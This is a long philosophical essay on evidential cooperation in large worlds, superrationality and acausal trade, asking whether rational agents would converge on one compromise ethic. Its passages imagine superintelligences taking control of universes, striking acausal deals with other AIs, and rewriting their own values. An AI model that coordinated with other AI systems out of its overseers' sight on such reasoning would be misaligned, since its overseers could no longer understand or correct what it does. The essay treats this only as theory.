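# Would cooperation across the multiverse lead all rational agents to one morality?

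## How agents who never meet could have reason to cooperate

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent can have reason to promote the values of others it will never meet, because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting its own values. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), calling it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The newer name appears in the *Overview*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which did some of the research on ECL but does not currently prioritise it.

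Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. If he is right, and if agents of nearly every kind would join, then agents who started out wanting quite different things would all serve one standard. Whether that standard deserves to be called a universal morality depends on several premises. The first concerns a game between two players who cannot talk to each other, and it does not involve ethics.

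### The dilemma against a near-copy

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player cares only about their own money. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it pays $5 instead of $3, and against a defector, it pays $1 instead of nothing. So two players who reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

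Now suppose the other player is an atom-by-atom copy of you, facing the same choice in an identical room. You can't influence the copy. But if you both decide deterministically, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are $3 each if you cooperate and $1 each if you defect. Oesterheld then considers near-copies. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third reads the instructions in a different font. These differences don't affect how they think about the dilemma, so your choice is still strong evidence about theirs. The evidence gets weaker as the differences increase. In this literature, "correlation" means the degree to which one agent's choice is evidence about another's.

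The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reached the same conclusion without any copying. In a column first published in *Scientific American* in June 1983, he described a letter asking twenty friends to each send back a single move, which would be played against all nineteen others at the payoffs above. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if reason determines what to do here, it determines the same move for everybody, so a rational player is choosing between the $57 world and the $19 world. He compared this to long division. Someone who is about to write 49 as the answer to 507 ÷ 13, but catches the mistake and writes 39, will now expect every other careful calculator to write 39 too, even though the correction hasn't changed anyone else's answer.

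Hofstadter called a group of reasoners superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Later writers use the word more loosely, to mean choosing on the assumption that agents who reason as you do will make the same choice.

Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, which paid the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. One of the cooperators had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result gives some reason not to assume too quickly that other clever people think alike, though it doesn't refute an argument about ideal reasoners. Oesterheld writes that if he got such a letter, he would not treat it as almost certain that the others would decide as he did.

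### What causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about

One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, told Hofstadter that he had wanted to cooperate and had lost sleep over it, but that his choice wouldn't affect what anyone else did. This reasoning is the core of causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what an act causes. In evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what the act is evidence for.

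Both theories assume that the agent has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers are such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility (the average of the numbers, weighted by probability). A utility function need not be selfish. Both a sadist and someone who cares only about reducing suffering, wherever it occurs, have one.

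Treat the dollars as utility and the disagreement comes down to which probabilities go into the average. A causal decision theorist starts with some probability *q* that the other player cooperates. Her own act can't change *q*, so she uses the same *q* for both options:

- cooperating is worth 3*q*
- defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*

Defecting is worth 1 + *q* more than cooperating, whatever the value of *q*. For each option, an evidential decision theorist uses the probability that the other player cooperates *given* that she herself chooses that option. If near-copies make the same choice 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so she cooperates. At these payoffs, she cooperates whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, about 71%.

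The two theorists can agree on every fact about the case, including the 80%, but they disagree about whether the 80% is relevant to the choice. Decision theories other than evidential decision theory can also support cooperation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as though settling the output of every instance of its decision procedure at once, and some variants of causal decision theory.

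### Why the world has to be large

Superrationality is not much use in daily life because we usually know too much about each other. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who reads your postcard on its way to Hofstadter and, after years of accurate predictions, tells you that eighteen of your nineteen fellow players will defect. Your own choice then adds almost nothing to what you know about theirs, so you lose the reason to cooperate. Agents beyond the reach of any signal can't learn what the others chose, so they can keep that reason.

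The argument for cooperation assumes a large world. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe that holds a great many agents out of contact with one another. Infinite space would qualify, and he quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called it the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Eternal inflation (a theory in which new universes keep forming) and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would also qualify. None of these is certain, but Oesterheld argues that if you give even a 50% probability to a large world, you should mostly act as if you were in it, because your choice matters so much more there. He concedes that this fails for some values. Someone who cares about *average* welfare across everything that exists has more influence in a small world, and should lean towards acting as if the world is small.

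Besides a large world with many similar reasoners, the argument assumes that agents care about what happens in places they cannot reach. If an agent's utility function covers only its own experiences, or its own planet, nothing that distant agents do can benefit it. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who think about decision theory as we do but care only about other Namuhs, and who could not exist under our laws of physics. We can do nothing for the Namuhs, so they are left out of the cooperation. Most real people care about strangers to some extent, but less as distance increases.

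Finally, the agents have to want different things, or they would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld thinks they will, because an agent's skill at making decisions doesn't determine what it wants.

Here is how a trade would go. You care only about reducing suffering, and in your part of the world little suffering remains. You could go on and gain 1 unit by your own lights, or you could build a society of people who live happily and make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares about art and interestingness has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, while the creatures in it suffer badly and she could relieve them cheaply. If she thinks as you do, your turning to her values is evidence that she turns to yours. You are both better off than if each had gone on squeezing out the last unit at home. (Whether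 units of utility can be compared between agents like this is disputed; Oesterheld assumes it for now.)

### Why weak correlation might be enough

An agent whose values differ from yours is unlikely to be your near-copy. If you had only one potential partner, this would make cooperation hard to justify. Oesterheld calculates that helping a single partner is worthwhile only if the benefit you get from their cooperation exceeds what you give up, divided by the difference your cooperating makes to the probability of theirs. If that probability is 80% when you cooperate and 20% when you don't, the benefit must exceed 5/3 of what you give up. If the difference is one percentage point, the benefit must exceed 100 times what you give up.

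Even a weak correlation between agents' decisions can matter if there are enough agents. Oesterheld allows that 99.99% of agents might have no correlation with us in this decision. Suppose a billion agents remain, and your cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. Then you should expect 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate than if you don't.

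Whether you benefit from the ten million extra cooperators depends on whose values they help and whose they stop pursuing. Suppose that one agent in a thousand shares your values, and that each cooperator helps one value system picked at random in proportion to how many agents hold it. Then 10,000 of the ten million extra acts of help go to your values. But 10,000 of the extra cooperators also share your values and have stopped pursuing them to help somebody else, and you make 10,001. Your values therefore gain 10,000 benefits and suffer 10,001 losses, so cooperating is worthwhile if each benefit is slightly larger than each loss. The one percentage point hardly affects this result, because it scales the gains and losses alike, except for your own sacrifice, which is one loss among thousands. Treutlein finds the same thing in his formal model, where what you produce locally for your own values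 is negligible if there are enough players. All this assumes that you correlate with agents who have other values as much as with agents who share yours, which is open to doubt.

Oesterheld says that his case usually differs from Pascal's mugging, though both multiply a tiny probability by a huge number. In the mugging, a stranger promises you a reward so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. You will almost certainly get nothing, whereas a cooperator almost certainly gets something close to the expected result, because the small probability applies separately to each of very many agents. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. You can't say much about any single ball, but you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue ones. For a billion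 independent choosers, the chance variation in the number who cooperate (one standard deviation) is below 16,000, so a shift of ten million is far larger than chance would produce.

The argument depends on independence, but some doubts apply to all billion agents at once. Evidential reasoning may simply be a mistake, or similarity of thought may give no evidence across such distances. In either case, the number of extra cooperators is zero. Oesterheld therefore has to make an exception, as he does, for readers who are sceptical of the underlying assumptions. His reply works for someone who finds those assumptions reasonably likely. For someone who gives them one chance in a million and cooperates only because the world is so big, the argument looks like Pascal's mugging again.

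### Helping those who cannot help back

Superrational cooperation, unlike ordinary cooperation, doesn't require that those you help can help you in return. Oesterheld describes a circle of six players, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. The player you help can't help you directly. But if all six reason alike, you should give, because your giving is evidence that the player behind you gives too, and everyone ends up with $5 instead of $2. He then replaces the circle with a long list whose members don't know their positions. No chain of favours now leads back to you, but you still have reason to give, because you probably have a predecessor and your giving is evidence that they give to you.

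Cooperation on the list breaks down if everyone is told their position. Player 1 sees that nobody is behind her, so she keeps her money. Player 2 works this out and does the same, and so on down the list until everyone defects. Oesterheld's remedy is updatelessness, which means following the policy you would have chosen before learning your own situation. Players who did not know their positions would all have agreed to give, so updateless players still give once they know them.

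Across the multiverse, the agents who benefit from your cooperation may be much weaker than you, or may not know that your part of the world exists. Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Adopting a narrower rule is evidence that others are adopting narrower rules too, perhaps ones that exclude you. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a plain-language companion to the paper, advises benefiting whichever value system you are best placed to benefit, and expecting that whoever is best placed to benefit yours is doing the same.

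Free-riding fails for much the same reason. If Dennis has reason to favour the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", Dana has just as good a reason to favour an exception for Dana. Pretending to cooperate fails too. In ordinary life you can gain by merely looking cooperative, because people respond to what they see. But these agents can't observe each other, and one agent's half-hearted effort is evidence that others elsewhere are making half-hearted efforts too.

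### How this differs from acausal trade

Readers often confuse ECL with acausal trade, in which agents without contact make an exchange by each acting on a prediction or simulation of the other. For example, two programs that can read each other's source code might each decide to cooperate if and only if the other does. This creates an infinite loop, because each program must predict the other's prediction of it, and so on. Oesterheld notes that researchers have shown that programs can sometimes escape the loop.

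ECL doesn't require you to model any particular partner, because you can use your own decision to predict what everyone who reasons relevantly as you do will decide. Present-day humans could therefore use it, whereas writers on acausal trade mostly have superintelligent AIs in mind. But CLR points out that ECL relies on a stronger assumption in one respect, since your decision has to be informative about agents who share your way of reasoning but not your goals, and not just about duplicates in a duplicate world. The distinction between ECL and acausal trade is not sharp, and Oesterheld himself allows that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents don't have to do anything to establish the correlation.

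### The causalist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept that the world is large, that agents care about what happens far away, and that their choices are correlated, and still decline to cooperate. On this view, your choice has no effect on what the distant agents do. Cooperating only gives you evidence that they cooperate too, and it is irrational to give something up just to get good news. In a standard example, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. Chewing is evidence that you have the gene, but surely you should chew anyway.

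Oesterheld agrees about the gum but denies that the cases are alike. The gene is a common cause that influences the chooser, whereas two similar reasoners make correlated choices because they follow the same reasoning. He adds that even a strict evidential decision theorist may chew, since refusing gum because you read a study is only weak evidence about whether you carry a gene that makes people crave it.

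CLR answers the objection that cooperating means giving something up just to get good news by comparing it to flipping a light switch. It argues that in a lawful universe, flipping the switch doesn't change what was going to happen either, and that all anyone ever does is act in the way that best shifts their expectations toward their goals. This answers the suspicion that cooperation relies on magic, but I doubt it would persuade a committed causalist, who will say that the room would have stayed dark without the flip, while the distant agent would have cooperated even if you hadn't. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when you imagine having acted otherwise. No experiment can settle this, because if you cooperate with your copy and collect $3, the causalist will still say you could have had $5.

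Professional opinion, if anything, favours causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller sum on the table. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it foresaw that you would leave the smaller sum. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), whose survey Oesterheld cites, found that about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both and about 20% favoured taking the closed box alone. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld still finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing. If he is right, helping distant strangers is just a way for agents to get more of what they already want, and they next have to work out what they should all promote.

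## The argument that superrational agents would share one ethic

The idea that superrational agents should all promote the same thing is older than ECL. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in a comment under his own post on decision theory. He published the post on 7 June 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Another commenter had suggested that possible worlds can trade with each other. If so, Dai asked, shouldn't all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, in every possible world, make one global trade and adopt "a single set of preferences" as a compromise among everything they individually want? Issa Rice quotes the question in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on a later essay with the same title.

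Dai began with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code. If each adopts a common set of preferences in place of its own, both are in effect cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Dai thought the same reasoning applied to two agents in different possible worlds, if each has worked out that the other exists. If agents did this pair by pair, or all made one deal at once, they would all end up with common preferences. He posed this as a question, though, and soon saw that the agents would also need a rule for turning everyone's preferences and resources into a compromise. He asked whether the rule would have to be so fair or so obvious that everyone could agree to it without discussion.

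Later versions of the argument are more confident. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*, a project idea for a grantmaker called the Future Fund, credits Oesterheld with showing that fairly weak assumptions about the shape of the universe lead to "one optimal system of ethics", the compromise among all agents who cooperate acausally. According to the proposal, this would solve ethics for all practical purposes, although finding out what the compromise contains would take a lot more work. Oesterheld himself claims only that we can get at least weak evidence about what the distant cooperators want. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our better-informed descendants cooperate superrationally.

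A commenter on LessWrong went further than the proposal, arguing that trades among superintelligences would tend towards a single utility function, shaped mostly by the values that evolved social species share. Any sufficiently intelligent agent could work out this function, so the commenter concluded that one utility function is correct and moral realism is right. But moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants or agrees to, so a function built from what agents want seems an odd basis for it.

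### Alexander's route from trade to the moral law

Scott Alexander gives the most detailed version in *The Hour I First Believed*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 1 April 2018, eight months after Oesterheld's paper. He starts from the kind of multiverse Max Tegmark has proposed, in which every logically coherent mathematical structure exists and the simpler ones exist "more". In each universe, life leads to a civilisation, which builds a superintelligence that takes complete control. The superintelligences can't reach each other, but they can work out from first principles what other universes contain, so they can trade acausally. One that wants to protect all sentient beings might turn an uninhabited star into paperclips, and in exchange one that wants paperclips would leave a small civilisation alone in its own universe.

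Alexander thinks superintelligences would find it tedious to bargain over every star and would prefer a "values handshake". He introduces the idea with two AIs that do meet. Humans have built one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have built one that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, they waste resources, and the loser might do something desperate. Suppose both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning. They could divide the universe, or they could both rewrite themselves into one new AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

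In a made-up example, two regions have 100 tonnes of metal each. A tonne makes 3 crates of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks in the first region, and 1 crate of paperclips or 3 of thumbtacks in the second. If the paperclip AI gets 60% of each region and the thumbtack AI gets 40%, the paperclip AI makes 180 + 60 = 240 crates and the thumbtack AI makes 40 + 120 = 160. An AI that weights each crate of paperclips at 0.6 and each crate of thumbtacks at 0.4 would use the first region only for paperclips and the second only for thumbtacks. This would make 300 crates of each, which is better for both AIs than the split.

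But the example works only because the regions differ. If a tonne made one crate of either product everywhere, making only paperclips would maximise the same weighted sum. The thumbtack AI would refuse to merge on those terms, since it would be giving up a 40% chance of victory for nothing. A 60-40 weighting therefore does not necessarily produce a 60-40 mix, and Alexander's merged AI may need preferences that are not a simple weighted sum of the originals. Dai allowed for this in 2009, noting that the unified preferences need not be those of an expected utility maximiser.

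Alexander then extends the handshake to the whole multiverse. Each superintelligence estimates what kinds of superintelligence exist elsewhere, works out how they would all negotiate, and replaces its own values with an average of everybody's. He says that every sane superintelligence joins this pact because joining is always better than staying out, even from a purely selfish point of view, but he gives no argument that this is true in every case.

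So far, the strong would count for more than the weak, as in the 60-40 merger. To get to equal weights, Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God, who never predicts wrongly, tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now gets you nothing, but an updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50 on average.

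Alexander applies the same reasoning to a rich person whom a poor person asks for charity. If chance decided which of them would be rich, the rich person has reason to follow the policy that both would have wanted beforehand. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Powerful superintelligences might reason likewise and give weaker ones more weight than their strength would get them. Alexander admits that the analogy ignores some complications. Rice adds that nobody has specified the lottery that would decide which superintelligences become powerful. In the mugging, everyone knows that the coin was fair. But a superintelligence with very complicated values might have had no chance of becoming powerful in any version of events, and the mugging doesn't show whether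 to count it equally.

The last step of the argument equates the pact's goal with morality. If the members settle on equal weights, that goal is to maximise the total utility of all the entities "willing to join the pact". Alexander drops that qualification in his next sentence, where he writes that maximising the total utility of *all* entities is just the moral law, at least according to utilitarians. But most of the beings that utilitarians care about, including all farm animals, can't join the pact. Alexander does give reasons why the pact would care about those outside it: some of its members will have had altruistic creators, a primitive species may one day build a superintelligence that joins and bargains on its behalf, and mortals who do what the pact wants might qualify for a kind of provisional membership. These are reasons for the pact to give outsiders some weight, but they don't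 establish that it would give them as much weight as its members.

The meaning of "utility" also changes during the argument. For members of the pact, it measures how far the world matches their preferences, whatever those are, so the paperclip AI's utility goes up with every paperclip. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness, so a law that gives value to paperclips that make nobody happier is not theirs. The pact's law is closer to preference utilitarianism, but even this is usually about the preferences of beings whose lives can go well or badly.

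The essay then turns to theology, concluding that a necessary being spans all possible worlds, is identical to the moral law, watches what we do, and might reward us after death by running simulations of us. Alexander opens by saying that atheists should speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they were kidding. Near the end, he says that the reality might be a little more complex and that he still needs to think through part of it. It would therefore be unfair to hold him to the conclusion, but the individual steps are not jokes, and others have taken them seriously. Rice thinks the date was chosen to keep deniability, but finds the descriptions of the argument's ingredients basically accurate and considers it plausible that many or most superintelligences would follow one dominant "universal law". Rice also expects that law to look mostly alien to us, which is hard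 to reconcile with Alexander's assurance that it requires only that we be good people.

### The argument in six premises

Alexander relies on acausal trade and not on ECL, but both need roughly the same premises to reach a shared ethic. With ECL's account of cooperation, they are:

1. The world is large enough to hold a great many agents who can never affect one another.
2. These agents care about what happens in places they can't reach.
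3. An agent's decision to compromise is evidence that agents with other values decide the same way, and it is rational to act on this evidence.
4. Each agent expects to do at least as well, by its own standards, by joining the compromise as by staying out.
5. One compromise is best, and it is the same one for every agent.
6. Any agent that reasons well enough can find out the facts that fix this compromise, such as which agents exist, what they want and what they can do.

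If all six premises are true, every rational agent has reason to adopt the same aim. The think tank proposal's "fairly weak assumptions about the shape of the universe" supply only the first premise, which is the one critics have disputed least.

The argument depends on the premise that agents care about what happens in distant places, so it gives an agent that cares only about its own planet no reason to change. Unless rational agents must have this concern, the argument can show at most that all rational agents with it would share an aim.

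Causal decision theorists reject the premise about correlated reasoning, as the case of the copy showed, and Rice gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would change their minds. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI that starts with causal decision theory would improve its decision-making without ever becoming updateless. It would have a causal reason to prepare for anyone who will examine its code after the improvement, but no causal reason to honour correlations that don't pass through its own actions. Universes controlled by such AIs would be isolated, and the members of the pact would ignore them. Even among agents who accept evidential reasoning, correlation comes in degrees. Someone replied to *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics* that the agents who correlate with you may not be the ones who correlate with me, so your best compromise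 may differ from mine. If so, the premise that the best compromise is the same for everyone is false.

The participation constraint is the premise that everyone gains from joining. It fails when two agents want exactly opposite things. If one wants as many stars as possible and the other as few as possible, any change that pleases one displeases the other equally, so they have nothing to offer each other (although each might still trade with third parties). The premise is also doubtful for very powerful agents. An AI with nearly everything it could want has little to gain from anyone's help, and whether it joins depends on how much weight the others offer its goals. Rice notes that two superintelligences might also merge only with each other.

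Even if everyone gains from a compromise, it doesn't follow that they will all choose the same one. Two drivers who meet on an empty road can be certain that they both do better if they keep to the same side, and still not know which side to choose. Dai's question about an obvious rule is about this problem. The agents would have to agree, without communicating, on how much each of them counts and how to put their utilities on one scale. If several answers are equally reasonable, agents who reason perfectly can end up pursuing different compromises.

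The last premise is that the relevant facts are open to all, but agents differ in what they can find out about each other. Lukas Gloor gives examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*. In a world where all evolved beings happen to hold the same values, nobody would have much basis for guessing what agents elsewhere might want. Simple value systems such as utilitarianism are presumably familiar to many civilisations, and parochial ones only to a few. The think tank proposal treats the ethical systems and bargaining methods found on Earth as a sample from which to extrapolate, which is expected to replace total uncertainty with uncertainty that we can at least put numbers on. This is a reasonable hope for research, but the premise requires much more, because two agents with different samples could make careful estimates that don't match.

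### What would converge

If all six premises hold, an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible would join the compromise and turn some of its iron into habitats for creatures it doesn't care about.

The AI may have adopted the compromise as an aim without changing its final values (what it wants for its own sake). It can still want nothing but paperclips and build the habitats because doing so is evidence that agents elsewhere are making paperclips. If it became convinced that the correlation was an illusion, it would melt the habitats down. In the 2009 discussion, one reply to Dai was that agents can merge without changing their preferences. The same system of three cooperating agents can equally well be described as three agents, as two (one of them a merger), or as one.

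Alexander's pact goes further, because its members replace their values. An AI that had done this would want the habitats for their own sake, and wouldn't melt them down whatever it later discovered about correlation. Two AIs that meet might rewrite themselves to secure a deal, since each can perhaps inspect the other's new code, but agents in separate universes can't do this. A paperclip maximiser that practises ECL could still have a reason to rewrite itself, since this would be evidence that others are making themselves equally reliable. But if its case for ECL turned out to be wrong, it would have given up paperclips permanently and received none in return. It seems safer to keep its old values and serve the compromise for as long as the argument looks sound, at least for an agent that trusts itself to stick to its policy.

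So the argument mainly supports agents converging on the aims they *adopt*. It can't show that good reasoning leads agents to want the same things in the first place, because it starts from agents who want different things, including a paperclip maximiser that reasons as well as the others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which is about trade between people with different ideals, similarly distinguishes such trade from full convergence of values, in which case people would spend their resources on their shared values without needing to trade. The argument is thus compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

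Agents that adopt the same aim may still act very differently. Suppose the AI's universe has plenty of iron and no planet that could support life. The AI may serve the compromise best by making paperclips, as it would have done anyway. A partner whose universe is full of warm, wet planets may make none. An observer who saw only their actions would not guess that they shared a goal. The think tank proposal's author accepts this in a reply to a reader, writing that agents with the same compromise goals can act very differently depending on context.

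Rice concludes that a universal law would be full of conditional clauses of the form "if your universe has this kind of resource, do that", so it wouldn't make all universes look alike. It could still be universal, just as "keep your promises" is a universal rule that requires different things of people who have made different promises. But with enough clauses, any behaviour would count as obeying the law. If one clause were "if you started out wanting paperclips, make paperclips", and there were a similar clause for every other goal, then all agents would obey the law by ignoring each other. For the law to be a compromise, its conditions have to concern what agents are in a position to do, not what they originally wanted.

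These are harder to keep apart than they look. If few others know about a parochial value system, as Gloor suggests, its adherents may often be best placed to serve it. Following the compromise could then mean that many agents keep doing much of what they were already doing. How much ECL would change the world depends on how often this happens, and nobody has a good estimate.

Agents can behave similarly without sharing an aim. In instrumental convergence, for example, agents with quite different goals all seek resources and self-preservation because these are useful for almost any goal.

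### Whether trade by simulation is possible

None of this would matter if agents in separate universes couldn't make a deal. In *Universes Out of Sync*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Heinen (2022) argues that they can't, because Alexander's superintelligences would have to simulate each other, and neither perfect nor imperfect simulations would work.

Heinen argues that a superintelligence can't trade with another universe by simulating it perfectly, because it would have to observe the simulation to find out what its trading partner will do. Heinen reasons that a perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe, and real universes can't communicate with each other, so the superintelligence can't communicate with the simulation and therefore can't observe it.

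The reasoning goes wrong at the second step. Alexander's universes can't communicate because nothing connects them, whatever they are like inside. A simulation that runs on your computer is connected to you, however exact it is. Similarly, a perfect replica of a remote island would not be remote if you built it in your local harbour. Heinen makes a better point when he says that events in the simulation would influence its host and make the host diverge from its original path. If my partner's behaviour depends on watching me, we are back in the infinite loop of agents predicting each other's predictions. Agents can sometimes escape this loop by proving things about each other's programs without running them.

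Heinen argues that even a slight error in a simulation would grow until the simulated universe no longer matched the real one, and nobody could detect this without observing the real one. Simpler minds also couldn't simulate more complex ones, so the traders would have to agree on a limit to their own complexity, which would itself require acausal trade. This is a fair objection to Alexander's assumption that superintelligences can determine exactly what happens in other universes at each moment. It is a weaker objection to the pact, for which he asks them only to calculate the most likely distribution of superintelligences. Trading with someone also requires predicting only one of their decisions, not their entire history. Anyone can predict that a working calculator will display 39 for 507 ÷ 13 without knowing how it is built. Whether the decisions of superintelligences are predictable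 in this way is an open question, but small errors about their surroundings don't settle it.

Most of the objection doesn't apply to ECL, because ECL doesn't use simulations. An agent doesn't need to follow what happens in any particular universe or be as complex as its partners. Heinen also argues against Tegmark's multiverse, saying that we don't understand consciousness well enough to call it mathematical. But ECL doesn't depend on that multiverse, since ordinary infinite space would be enough.

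Part of his objection still applies, because agents who practise ECL have to estimate what the others want and can't check their estimates against anything. Suppose one agent concludes that 60% of the weight in the compromise belongs to those who want less suffering and 40% to those who want more art, while another agent, working from a different sample of minds, concludes the reverse. Where the two goals compete on roughly equal terms, the first agent will relieve suffering and the second will make art. Each will believe it is following the common compromise, and neither will learn that the other reached a different estimate.

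## The compromise utility function and the choice of weights

Agents who sincerely want to follow the common compromise need to agree on more than a list of goals. The weighted sum that Oesterheld wants them all to maximise, the compromise utility function, looks like this:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first cooperator's utility function, w₁ is its weight, and so on for all n cooperators. The two agents with opposite estimates about suffering and art used the same formula with different weights.

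Utilities are added up, rather than combined in some other way, because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks gambles by expected utility, as each cooperator does, and ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every cooperator does, then it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' utilities. Harsanyi applied this to social welfare, but here it is used only as a mathematical result about the form of U. It leaves the weights almost entirely open. Even an agent that put all the weight on its own goals would meet both conditions.

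### Why everyone has to use the same weights

In a simple example, two farmers, A and B, live in parts of the universe that can never be in contact. A wants as many crates of apples as possible to be grown, no matter where, and B wants the same for beans. A has one plot that can grow 2 crates of apples or 7 of beans, and another that can grow 4 of apples or 5 of beans. B has one plot that can grow 2 crates of beans or 7 of apples, and another that can grow 4 of beans or 5 of apples. If each farmer grows only the crop they want, A gets 2 + 4 = 6 crates of apples and B gets 6 crates of beans.

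If both farms maximise U, with utility measured in crates and a weight of 0.5 on each goal, every plot grows whichever crop it yields more of. A grows 12 crates of beans and B grows 12 crates of apples, so both get twice what they had alone.

Suppose instead that each farm gives its own goal a weight of 0.6 and the other's 0.4. A still grows beans on its first plot, because 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 is more than 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But it grows apples on its second plot, because 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 is more than 0.4 × 5 = 2. B does the reverse, and each goal ends up with 7 + 4 = 11 crates. This is wasteful, because if both farms switched crops on their second plots, A would grow 5 crates of beans instead of 4 of apples, B would grow 5 crates of apples instead of 4 of beans, and each goal would gain a crate.

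Oesterheld argues that whenever cooperators favour their own goals, some gains are left over, so they have reason to keep trading until they all use the same weights. He was only moderately confident that this is always true and had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved that, under two conditions, cooperators with different weights always leave some gains unclaimed, so the outcome is not Pareto-optimal (it could be better for someone without being worse for anyone).

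One condition is that each part of the world adds its own amount to an agent's utility, whatever happens elsewhere. This is true of someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, but not of someone who cares about average happiness. Oesterheld gives another exception, an agent who wants there to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous mathematical conjecture) somewhere in the multiverse. Writing a proof helps this agent only if nobody else has written one.

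The other condition is that agents can shift their efforts between goals smoothly, at a gradually changing rate of exchange. The farms don't meet it, because each plot switches abruptly from one crop to the other, so a slight bias does no harm. A could give its own goal a weight of up to 5/9 and still grow beans on both plots. Treutlein expects that abrupt switches like these leave room for slightly different weights, and that the result otherwise holds.

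So efficient cooperators must share a set of weights, but this doesn't tell them which set to share. Here is what happens if both farms use the same weights:

| Weight on A's goal | Crates of apples (for A) | Crates of beans (for B) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22% | 0 | 18 |
| 22% to 44% | 7 | 16 |
| 44% to 56% | 12 | 12 |
| 56% to 78% | 16 | 7 |
| Above 78% | 18 | 0 |

None of these outcomes can be improved for one farm without making the other worse off. But the participation constraint rules out the top and bottom rows, because each farm must get at least the 6 crates it would get alone. Among the other three, A prefers a weight of 0.6 on its own goal, which gives it 16 crates, and B prefers the same weight on its own. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), a workshop paper that Treutlein co-wrote, notes that research on cooperation between learning agents typically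 studies situations with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. Many real situations are more like that of the farms, with several efficient outcomes and agents who prefer different ones.

### Equal weights depend on the scale

The case for the middle row, that it treats the farms equally, depends on measuring utility in crates. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by 1.5 doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers, so we could also write A's utility as 1.5 for each crate of apples and leave B's at 1 for each crate of beans. Equal weights would then count a crate of apples for 1.5 crates of beans, exactly as weights of 0.6 and 0.4 did before. The outcome would be 16 crates for A and 7 for B, even though A's preferences haven't changed.

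Equal weights therefore mean nothing without a normalisation, a rule for putting different agents' utilities on one scale. As Oesterheld says, normalising only moves the problem, because choosing a scale for each utility function is the same task as choosing its weight.

A simple rule, range normalisation, sets each agent's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Both farms can get anything from 0 to 18 crates, so the rule gives each farm 12, as symmetry suggests. Oesterheld objects that the rule can fail badly when the partners are unequal. If a millionaire and a beggar have different preferences and give equal weight to each other's, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

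Suppose A's two plots were ten times as productive and B's were unchanged. Working alone, A would get 60 crates of apples and B would still get 6 crates of beans. If all four plots grew apples, A would get 72 crates, and if they all grew beans, B would get 126. Range normalisation therefore divides A's utility by 72 and B's by 126, so a crate of apples counts as much as 1.75 crates of beans. At that rate, A's first plot should grow 70 crates of beans instead of 20 of apples, and the other three plots should grow apples. B would then get 70 crates instead of 6, but A would get 52, 8 fewer than it would get alone.

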